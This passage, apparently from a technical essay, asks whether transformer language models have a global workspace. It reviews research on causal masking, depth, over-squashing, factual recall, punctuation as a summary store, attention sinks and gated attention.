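A more direct test moved information down the layers, which doesn't normally happen in a transformer. The researchers took questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. They recorded the vector at "Imagine" or "is" in one layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so the model could process it again with the lower layers. At least one choice of layers corrected the answer in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

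Those percentages are generous, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 40 layers has 780 pairs. But the successes at "is" were concentrated among insertions of upper-layer vectors into lower layers, as the depth explanation predicts. So in many of these failures, the network probably had a process that could have used the content, but it was in an earlier layer that the content could no longer reach.

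This weakens the argument that depth can replace the brain's recurrent loops, because later layers in these models seem to only incompletely repeat the work of earlier ones. The problem may be smaller in stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got nearly all the two-hop questions right in the study by Gurnee and colleagues, although those questions may have been easier. In practice, Biran and colleagues expect that letting a model write out its steps would work far better than moving vectors between layers.

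### The case for the last position

The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the stream at the last position alone. That position is therefore a bottleneck, since everything in the prompt that influences the next token has to pass through one vector of fixed size.

The last position is also the only one where the model can combine any two parts of the prompt. Information from two different positions can be combined only at the later position or after it. Of the ten possible pairs among the five words, the stream at "dog" can combine the six drawn from the first four words, while the stream at "because" can combine all ten. If a workspace is where contents become usable together, the last position is the best candidate.

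The two-hop results fit this picture because the second answer appears at the last position. Claude's mental arithmetic also fits, because its steps appear in order at that position.

### How information gets lost on the way

Squeezing a long text into one vector loses information. In graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes, researchers call this kind of loss over-squashing. A node receives input from more and more other nodes, and its fixed-size vector cannot preserve it all. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers need glasses!* that something similar happens at the last position of a transformer.

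Their analysis counts the paths by which a token can influence the final vector. In each layer, information either stays where it is or moves to a later position. The number of paths from position $i$ to the last position through $L$ layers is therefore

$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}.$$

With five positions and three layers, the first token has 15 paths to the final vector, and the following ones have 10, 6, 3 and 1. Early tokens therefore have many more ways to influence that vector. Barbero and colleagues proved that a token's influence is at most a constant times the sum over its paths, with each path weighted by the attention along it.

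This is an upper limit, so a token with many paths may still have little influence. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, but in real heads they depend on the text. The last token's only path runs up its own stream, and the residual connection keeps that path open at every layer.

Still, the predicted asymmetry showed up in Gemini 1.5, one of Google's leading models at the time. The researchers gave it long strings of ones with a single zero at the start or the end, and asked for the digit in that position. The model did considerably better when the zero came first. When the zero came last, the model began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. If a head spread its attention evenly over 300 digits, the zero would make up only a third of a percent of the mixture.

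Barbero and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if two strings differ only in how many times the last token is repeated, their final vectors become arbitrarily similar as the strings grow longer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the model can no longer distinguish the strings. In Gemma 7B, a smaller open model from Google, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of precision at about 50 repeated digits. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

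Repeated digits are an extreme case, and these models are now old. But the paths and the rounding result from the design, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) still describes the collapse as disproportionately affecting the last token.

In the theory, contents compete for the workspace, and the current task helps decide which ones win. The last position has limited capacity, as a workspace should, but that limit works only partly by selecting what is relevant to the task. Which information survives also depends on a token's place in the text and the number of similar tokens around it, and neither has much to do with relevance. The task still has some influence, since Gemini's answers improved significantly when the prompt included a hint that the digit was not necessarily a one and that the model should check carefully.

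### Every position is last once

The case for treating the last position as special is weaker when the model is generating text. After "Maria fed the dog because it was", the last position is "was". Once the model adds "hungry", that becomes the last position, and "was" is one of the earlier positions it reads from. Each position is last for only one step, so it would be odd to locate a lasting workspace in the last position.

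Because of causal masking, later words cannot change the stream at "was", so any integration there happens whether or not the text continues. Similarly, if the prompt in the two-hop experiment had continued with "is a well-known artist", the stream at "is" would still have represented Yoko Ono, because she was a likely continuation at that point.

Training also suggests that the last position is not special, since the model is trained to predict the next token at every position. When the model reads a prompt, the program running it ignores the predictions at all positions but the last.

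Much of the computation behind an answer also happens before the last position. In LLaMA 2 13B, John Lennon was readable at "Imagine" by about layer 8 of 40. In three of the six models, John Lennon became readable at "is" later, on average, than Yoko Ono did. The averages cover different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. But this order would make sense if the attention heads at "is" sometimes fetched information about Lennon's wife directly from the stream at "Imagine", without first copying Lennon's identity.

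Claude can also make a decision before the last position. In Nanda's example of the choice between A and B, the decision to repeat or switch was already present at the end of the user's message.

### Whether positions work for later ones

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons an earlier position might compute information that later positions use. The model might compute it there because it will be useful later, which the paper calls pre-caching, or it might compute it for the prediction at that position and the result also turns out to be useful later, which the paper calls breadcrumbs. If pre-caching is common, part of the computation at each position is preparation for later positions, which makes the traffic between positions look more like a broadcast.

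To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Normally, when a model predicts a word badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and at the earlier positions that fed into it. The adjustment to earlier positions rewards them for helping later ones. Wu and colleagues blocked that adjustment and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but it has never learned to prepare anything there for later use.

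The first experiment used an artificial task in which computing values in advance helps. Each input was a random number $x$, and the correct output was usually that same number, but with probability $p$ it was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. The easy method is to compute each sine as its number arrives and add up the stored values when the sum is required. When $p$ is 1%, there is a 90% chance that a given sine won't be used at any later position. Even so, normally trained models computed the sines in advance and reached an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

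The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and measured their prediction loss (lower is better).

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to other positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%. Most of what later positions use is therefore a by-product of earlier predictions, at least in a model of this size. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with scale. Today's leading models may prepare much more for later positions, but we can't tell how much from this trend alone.

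Later research has found both patterns. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear predictors to read upcoming tokens from a single stream in Gemma 2. The predictors tended to rely less on features that owed more to pre-caching, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. But they looked only a few tokens ahead, and a linear predictor might miss a plan that takes further processing to carry out.

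*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. In models trained on text from an artificial grammar, the internal states before each output mainly contained information about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, they contained a comparatively large amount of information about later steps. Claude also plans further ahead when it writes rhymes.

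Under global workspace theory, a breadcrumb that many later components can use is as available to them as a plan would be, because the theory does not require a process to prepare its results for others. Both explanations also count against treating the last position as the only place where information is integrated, because in both, earlier positions compute part of what the answer depends on.

### Giving the model the prompt twice

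If masking keeps useful information from reaching early positions, giving the model the same text twice should help. The second copy of "Maria" comes after the first copy of every other word, so its stream can include information about the dog. Each of the five words now has a position that can receive information from the other four, so all 20 ordered pairs of words are open. The mask itself has not changed. It leaves open 45 of the 90 ordered pairs among the doubled text's ten positions, and the streams of the first copy are the same as before.

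*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) used this trick to represent the meaning of a sentence as a vector. It gave the model the sentence twice, with an instruction to rewrite or repeat it, and took the vectors only from the second copy.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeated whole prompts for versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, repetition improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none, without making the answers longer. When the models could reason in writing first, repetition helped slightly or not at all. This is probably because models trained to reason often restate parts of the request unprompted, which gives them a second copy of those parts.

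An earlier paper, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating the question neither improved nor worsened answers on three sets of reading and knowledge questions. However, it repeated only the question. If all the copies come after a passage, the streams over the passage still contain nothing about the question, so repetition would not add the most useful new connections, those from the question to the passage.

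The gains from repeating whole prompts suggest that one-way reception makes some processing at early positions worse, because it lacks information that arrives later, and that the last position cannot fully make up for this. If the last position could integrate everything equally well from a single copy, the second copy should have made little difference.

### What "global" can mean

Whether a transformer's broadcast can be global depends on what counts as a receiver.

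If every token position counts as a receiver, content is not broadcast globally under causal masking. Content at one position can reach only later positions, which on average are half of the others. Content that could reach nearly all positions forms at the start of the text, where the model has the least context.

The network's components are better candidates, because they process the information. Each head and each MLP runs again at every new position. A content at "dog" cannot affect how the MLP in layer 50 processed "Maria", but it can affect how the same MLP processes "because". As long as the text continues, masking therefore does not permanently exclude any component, but depth does exclude some. If the content formed in layer 40, the components in the first 40 layers cannot read it at "because" or at any later position.

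Defenders of a single workspace can reply that the broadcast is spread over time, with each token position as one moment. This is a good answer to the worry about masking, but the comparison with a mind is imperfect because a brain region can update what it holds when it receives a broadcast, while a stream cannot change once the model has computed it. If a story reveals on its last page that the dog was a toy, later positions can represent the toy, but the streams for the first page still represent a living dog, and attention can still retrieve that representation.

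The reply also requires that contents count as broadcast if they are available to be read, even if nothing reads them. No later position reads the stream at "was" if the text ends there, and thousands may read it if the text continues, but its contents are the same either way. It would be strange if they were broadcast in one case and not in the other. Availability is also the more natural reading of the theory, since Dehaene and Naccache describe a broadcast as letting any processor read the information and act on it.

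Even at later positions, the lower layers never receive what the upper layers have computed unless the model outputs it as text. Within a forward pass, "global" can therefore mean at most that content is available to all higher layers, at the same position and at later ones. Content that forms a third of the way up the network can reach the remaining two-thirds of the layers, while content that forms near the top can reach only a few.

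## How much information crosses between positions at each layer

Causal masking and depth limit which positions can receive a piece of information. Within a forward pass, positions exchange information only through attention, so the size of the keys and values limits how much they can receive. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers, each position stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each 128 numbers long. Later positions can read at most these 2,048 numbers from it at each layer, half as many as its residual stream contains. The only other channel is the token the model chooses, which can carry far less information.

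The ceiling is a poor guide to how much of this capacity the model uses. Researchers usually estimate that by altering or blocking something at one position and measuring how much the answer changes. The results are changes in accuracy or probability rather than bits, and they may hold only for the task tested.

### Weights, patches and cuts

Attention weights are the easiest thing to record because the model already computes them. A weight of 0.9 shows that a head took most of its mixture from one position, but not that the model used that information. The value vector at that position may be so short that it adds almost nothing. Attention sinks are an extreme case, and *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes the sink as an attractor that conveys no meaning. Even a large contribution has no effect if no later component uses it or if another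 head cancels it.

Researchers can partly correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, went further and took the model's output into account. They scored the connection from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$I_\ell(i,j) = \left|\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}\right| ,$$

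where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the task. If small changes to the weights would leave the loss the same, the score is zero, however large the weights are. But the score is an extrapolation from small changes, and removing the connection altogether could have a different effect.

In activation patching, an experimenter runs two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and then runs the later layers. If the answer changes, the model uses something in that vector. If the answer stays the same, the vector may be irrelevant, or other positions may hold copies of the same content.

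Cutting attention between chosen positions can help show which connection carries the content. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, which sets a connection's score to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights then grow because they must still add up to one. Suppose a head gives "dog" a weight of 0.67, "Maria" 0.24 and "fed" 0.09. Without "dog", the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The model's answer might change because the head no longer takes in "dog" or because it now takes in three times as much of "Maria".

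He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, avoided this by setting the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the others at 0.24 and 0.09. But the weights then add up to only 0.33, and the network was never trained on such a mixture. With either method, information may also have crossed in an earlier layer or may travel through a third position. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked several neighbouring layers at a time.

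### Facts gathered at the end of a name

Geva and colleagues used their method to study how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested about 1,200 prompts on each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and included only prompts that the model completed correctly. Blocking the last position from reading the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the relation, "is owned by", in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35–45%.

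They then examined the subject's last token, here "Music". At each layer they turned its vector into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

The model gathers many facts at the end of a name, although answering the prompt takes only one. When the question comes after the name, masking prevents the question from influencing what the model gathers there, so it has to collect facts that could answer many possible questions. This makes the end of a name a promising place to look for widely available content.

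Later positions receive only part of the information stored at the subject. In 68% of the prompts, the attention output at the last position had the correct answer as its top word in at least one layer, although that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. The attention heads had therefore selected one fact from many. If "owner" and "founder" are both stored at "Music" but only the owner is copied to the last position when the model answers a question, no computation at that position can combine the two.

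Later studies support this account of where facts come together but revise how and when. In GPT-2, cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token cut the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at this position. Gathering facts in those models may therefore depend more on information moving between positions.

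The timing also varies. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout with prompts in English and other languages, and found that information about both the subject and the relation reaches the last position in layers 10 to 20. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that information about the subject mattered most in the later layers of the models it examined.

### Label words and punctuation

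Models also collect information at words that have little content themselves. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new case to classify. When they blocked the label words from reading the preceding text in the first five layers, the models' predictions changed substantially. Blocking the label words in the last five layers had almost no effect, and neither did blocking randomly chosen other words.

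In the deeper layers, the model usually predicted the label that received more attention from the last position. Replacing the examples with stored vectors for their label words made the models 1.8 times as fast and only slightly reduced their performance. So for this task, a few positions can replace much of the context.

Punctuation can play a similar role. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. The researchers replaced the value vectors from "John hates parties," with those from "John loves parties," and held the attention weights fixed so that the model could not shift attention away from the altered words.

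| Value vectors replaced | Change in the score gap between right and wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The phrases, but not their commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |
| Both | −75% |

The effects of changing the phrase and the comma separately add up to the effect of changing both. Each seems to have supplied about half of what the model used. Changing only one would have done little if the comma had been a backup for the phrase. When the researchers ended each phrase with a full stop instead, the full stop's relative effect grew as they added irrelevant text after it. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 extra tokens.

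On real film reviews, removing the direction that represents sentiment from every token lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas produced nearly half of that drop, lowering accuracy to 82%.

These findings do not carry over to every model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models on puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set chosen vectors to zero, one layer at a time. The full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the answer in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma.

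They also replaced the vector at a single full stop with one from another puzzle. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that fit the new puzzle rose from about 20% to about 60% when they did this at layer 4, then fell back at later layers. Gemma's answers hardly changed. Setting vectors to zero is a crude intervention, but this swap supports the same conclusion. Punctuation seems to be a convenient place to store a summary, and some models use it much more than others.

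### How the traffic changes with depth

A simple hypothesis is that a model collects information from other positions in its lower layers and works on it internally in the upper ones. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this on models with six to seven billion parameters. In one experiment, they froze the vectors at all earlier positions at some layer, so that every higher layer read the same vectors. This tested whether later layers need the earlier positions to be processed further. In another, they replaced those vectors with random ones to test whether later layers still need their contents at all.

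The models did about as well as before on capital-city questions when the researchers froze the top half of the layers or introduced random vectors in the top 30%. In the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the researchers also replaced the vector at "Italy" with the one for "France". This changed the answer to Paris when done in the lower two-thirds of the network, but the answer remained Rome when it was done in the top third, presumably because the necessary information had already reached the last position.

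Other tasks fit the hypothesis less well. On sums of single-digit numbers, random vectors were harmless only in about the top tenth of the layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. On questions about a passage, Mistral 7B needed its earlier positions up to about layer 30 of 32.

He and colleagues found a clearer exception in Qwen3-8B. They gave it prompts such as "The visitor signed the register with the name Einstein" and asked for the name. They let information about the name reach the last position only through a window of 8, 10 or 12 neighbouring layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network. Success peaked around layer 20 for the narrowest window, dropped around layer 24, and recovered near the top. Cutting attention to the name also caused the most failures around layer 20 and near the top.

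The tasks may differ because the model has to look up a capital after identifying the country, whereas if it only has to repeat a name, it can fetch that name just before producing it. If so, the amount of information that crosses between positions at a given layer depends on the task as well as the model. The heads that relay J-space content, which cluster in the first half of Claude's workspace band, would then account for only part of that information.

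He and colleagues also found that positions can affect one another without passing on the content itself. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the last position attend to both. In almost half of the cases, Qwen gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five kinds of prompt, it often gave a wrong name or none. In those two, the last position attended much less to the name than before, and restoring its original attention corrected almost all of these failures.

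The other words did not seem to have stored copies of the name, because when the last position could read only those words, almost all its answers were wrong. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" led to more correct answers, while an incorrect profession or the phrase "a human" made little difference. Most of the words evidently passed on information about where to look. Letting them read the name in only layers 5 and 6 restored much of the model's accuracy. A position's effect on a later answer therefore does not show that the position stores or broadcasts the content of that answer.

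### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Patching and cutting show whether information matters, but not whether something combines it. Partial information decomposition addresses this by dividing what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S .$$

The redundant part $R$ is available from either source, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are each available from only one, and the synergistic part $S$ is available only from both together. Suppose two heads each send a random bit to a neuron that responds when exactly one of the bits is 1. Either bit alone gives no information about the response, but the two together determine it, so there is one bit of synergy. If both heads instead always sent the same random bit and the neuron output that bit, there would be one bit of redundancy.

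In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method that follows two components over time. For six kinds of prompts, from grammar correction to creative thinking, they had models write 100 tokens and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token. They then estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next for each pair of heads. In one model, they compared experts (alternative MLPs within a layer) instead of heads.

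Synergy was highest in the middle layers of models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while redundancy dominated near the input and output. In Pythia 1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. Training half of the heads in a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning improved accuracy most when those heads were the most synergistic half. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

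The synergy measurements compare pairs of heads using only the length of each head's output, so they do not measure how much information moves between token positions. A head that carries "dog" at one token and "fire" at another has the same measured activity at both if the two outputs are equally long. Synergy between two heads also does not show that any component uses their contents jointly. The measurements therefore do not establish that the middle layers are a transformer's workspace, although a similar analysis of the human brain finds high synergy in regions that neuroscientists associate with a global workspace.

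The pairwise comparison is a practical compromise. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that decomposing the information in all the units at once is intractable. The results also depend on a choice of definition, because the three known amounts of mutual information cannot fix four unknowns and researchers have to define one of them separately. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues define redundancy using the smaller of the amounts that the two sources provide about each outcome. For a target made of two independent bits, one from each source, this definition yields one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, though it would be more natural to say that each source supplies a unique bit. The noise experiments are therefore better evidence that these heads matter than that they combine information.

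### The same fact in two slots

Whether a model can use a piece of information may also depend on the format in which it arrives. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied this in *Slot Machines* by giving Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Their classifiers could recover Bob's trait almost perfectly, and Alice's with high accuracy, from the vector at a full stop in Bob's description. The classifiers read the two traits along nearly unrelated directions (the correlation between their weights was 0.11). Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

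They then patched all the tokens of one sentence, in every layer, and asked different questions. In two of the tests they patched a second sentence as well, so that every name and trait remained somewhere in the list.

| Question | Patching Alice's sentence | Patching the next sentence, about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone tall? | Strong effect | Virtually none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Strong effect | None |
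| Who came after Alice? | Strong effect | Clear effect |

Qwen can still report that Alice is tall after the text has moved on to Bob, because attention heads can fetch the fact from Alice's tokens. A simple classifier can also read a copy of the fact at Bob's tokens, but Qwen does not use that copy to answer such questions. The copy does help the model work out the order of the list and detect conflicts between neighbours. When the researchers altered the prior-entity slot at "cool" so that it represented the previous person as uncool, the model became more likely to report a conflict. This worked when they changed the input to the MLPs, but not when they changed the keys and values that later positions read.

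Alice's trait and Bob's trait pass the test of co-access at Bob's position, since the MLPs there can combine them. But the copy of Alice's trait at that position is not available for direct report. Two contents can therefore be usable together in one process without being broadcast to every other process.

Stronger models may be less limited. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences that attach two facts to one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who did what with the food, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

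### One content, one position, many readers

These results suggest a standard for global availability. One content, placed at one position, should be usable for many tasks at many later positions. To measure this, let $s_{t,p}$ be 1 if the answer to task $t$ at later position $p$ follows a swap made at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and 0 if it does not. The reach of that place is then

$$\text{reach}(i,\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|\,|P|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{p\in P} s_{t,p}(i,\ell),$$

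where $T$ is the set of tasks and $P$ the set of later positions. With sixteen tasks at five distances there are 80 combinations, and if 60 of the answers follow the swap, the reach is 0.75.

Each existing experiment meets only part of this standard. The France-to-China test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* covered the most tasks but altered every position.

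| Experiment | Positions altered | Kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps such as France for China in Claude (Gurnee and colleagues) | All | Sixteen |
| France for Italy (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | The country's name | One |
| Moods at commas (Tigges and colleagues) | Two commas | One |
| Facts at a full stop (Chauhan and colleagues) | One full stop | One |
| Traits in a list (Bogdan and Lindsey) | One or two short sentences | Three |

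Bogdan and Lindsey come closest, because they used the same kind of patch for several questions. The copy at Bob's tokens seemed available when the question was "Who came after Alice?" but useless when it was "Is anyone tall?", so testing only one question would have been misleading. Tigges and colleagues varied the distance to the later reader, but for only one task.

The missing experiment would swap "France" for "China" at a single position in a passage that only implies the country, then vary both the task and the distance to the position that uses the content. Researchers would make the swap once, save the key-value cache and continue from it separately for each question. Some questions would come immediately after the passage and others after 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens of neutral text. Causal masking keeps the passage's streams identical in every continuation, so all the questions would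 draw on the same instance of the content. Because each question runs separately, none could pick up clues from another's answer. The questions should include direct report, inference and comparison, since the content may be in a format that works for one of these and not the others.

Swapping at every position would show the method's maximum reach, and swapping at an unrelated word would show how often answers change by accident. Repeating the single swap at different layers would show how reach varies with depth. If the position holds a summary of several things, the swap should change only the country. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses this kind of edit on a full stop's encoding of a five-word list, replacing one word within it.

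A low reach would need a follow-up, because intact copies of "France" elsewhere could outweigh the altered one. Researchers could delete the country from J-space at every other position in the passage and leave "China" at just one. If nearly all the answers then matched "China", a single copy would be enough for many tasks, and the first swap would have failed because of the remaining copies of "France". If only the answers to some kinds of question matched it, the content would be available to some processes and not others, as in the entity slots. If the answers to nearby questions matched it but the answers to distant ones did not, the content would be available only locally, even though the causal mask allows every later position to read it.

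## Whether attention sinks and register tokens act as hubs

In a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the first token. Nearly all later tokens attend to a token like this, called an attention sink, so its position seems a likely place for a workspace shared by the whole text. Most sinks are at the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text, and others are at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

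The residual streams at these positions also contain unusually large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that when LLaMA2-7B read a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in one layer's streams were enormous. The largest was about 2,000, some 10,000 times the median. These massive activations always fell in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30 of 32. They are probably the unusually large vectors that led Nanda's team to leave out the first four tokens of each prompt when building a J-lens for Qwen.

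### A default place for attention

Softmax encourages sinks because a head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. Suppose that in "Maria fed the dog because it was", the first token, "Maria", gets a score of 5 from almost every query in one head. At the last position, "was", the other six tokens score 0 because none of them matches the query. "Maria" then receives 96% of the weight and each of the others less than 1%. If the value vector at "Maria" is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream at "was". If one of the other tokens instead matches with a score of 8, it receives 95% of the weight and the head copies its content as usual.

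This is called the no-op account of sinks, after the computer instruction that does nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports it by showing that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, despite the enormous numbers in the residual stream. The short key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

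*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head changes the current token's representation a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

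### Needed but nearly empty

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to let models process endless text. A program can save memory by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. The researchers tried this with Llama-2-13B on a long book and measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

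| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first four and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

A model can depend on a sink that carries no information about the text. The first row suggests that something vital to the model is at the start of the text, but the last row shows that the original words there hardly matter. In the example, removing "Maria" would raise the weight of each of the six irrelevant tokens from 0.6% to 17%, and the head would add a mixture of irrelevant content to the stream.

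Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for massive activations. When they set the four largest activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at one layer, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, but when they set them to their averages over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they can be the same for every text, so they work like a bias, a constant that a network adds to its calculations. When the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head to supply such a constant, it developed no massive activations.

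### Limiting the exchange between positions

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues think sinks also prevent over-mixing. Each layer of attention mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar. Attention weight that goes to a sink reduces this mixing. The researchers tested Gemma 7B by changing a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other positions when they removed the beginning marker.

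On this account, sinks should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In small models that the team trained from scratch, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and much more common when the texts were longer.

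Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report a result that is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They trained 7-billion-parameter models and varied which text positions counted towards the training loss. The share of heads with a sink was 46% when all positions up to 4,096 counted, 13% when only positions after about 1,000 counted, and 1.2% when only those after about 2,000 did, with little change in perplexity. If sinks mainly protected long contexts from over-mixing, training only on late positions should have produced more of them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help heads concentrate on nearby words when distant ones aren't useful.

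Both findings may be right, since one team varied the longest context that counted in training and the other mainly varied the shortest. Either way, sinks reduce how much information positions exchange, which is nearly the opposite of what a hub does.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) disputes the idea that sinks do nothing. In its measurements, value vectors at sinks tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens, so they cancel weak contributions from other positions. But a sink at the first token can do this with a constant vector that carries no information about the rest of the text.

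### Models without sinks

If sinks distributed information about the text, models that cannot form them should perform worse. Gated attention is one way to prevent sinks. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the vector at the receiving position. The network can therefore reduce a head's output wherever the head attends.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) showed that such gates remove sinks from models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, one gate per head cut the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 6.4% and left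 perplexity at 10.1. Gates whose setting did not depend on the input left most sinks in place. This supports the view that sinks are a makeshift way for a head to switch off depending on the context.

Another design adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax denominator of each head. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists two open-weight models that use it, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the weights become

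$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}},$$

so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as applying a gate to ordinary attention. Multiplying and dividing by $Z_i$ gives

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}\cdot\frac{Z_i}{Z_i+e^{b}} = A_{ij}\;\sigma(\log Z_i - b),$$

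where $A_{ij}$ is the ordinary weight and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With $b = 5$ and seven scores of 0, the gate lets through 4.5% of the head's output. If one of the scores rises to 8, it lets through 95%. A single number per head therefore does the job that "Maria" did in the earlier example. The number is fixed after training, so it cannot hold anything about a particular text.

### What the first token can pass on

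Under causal masking, the first token can send information to every later position but cannot receive any from them, so it can perform only one of a hub's two functions. If the first token is always the beginning-of-sequence marker, its residual stream is the same in every conversation.

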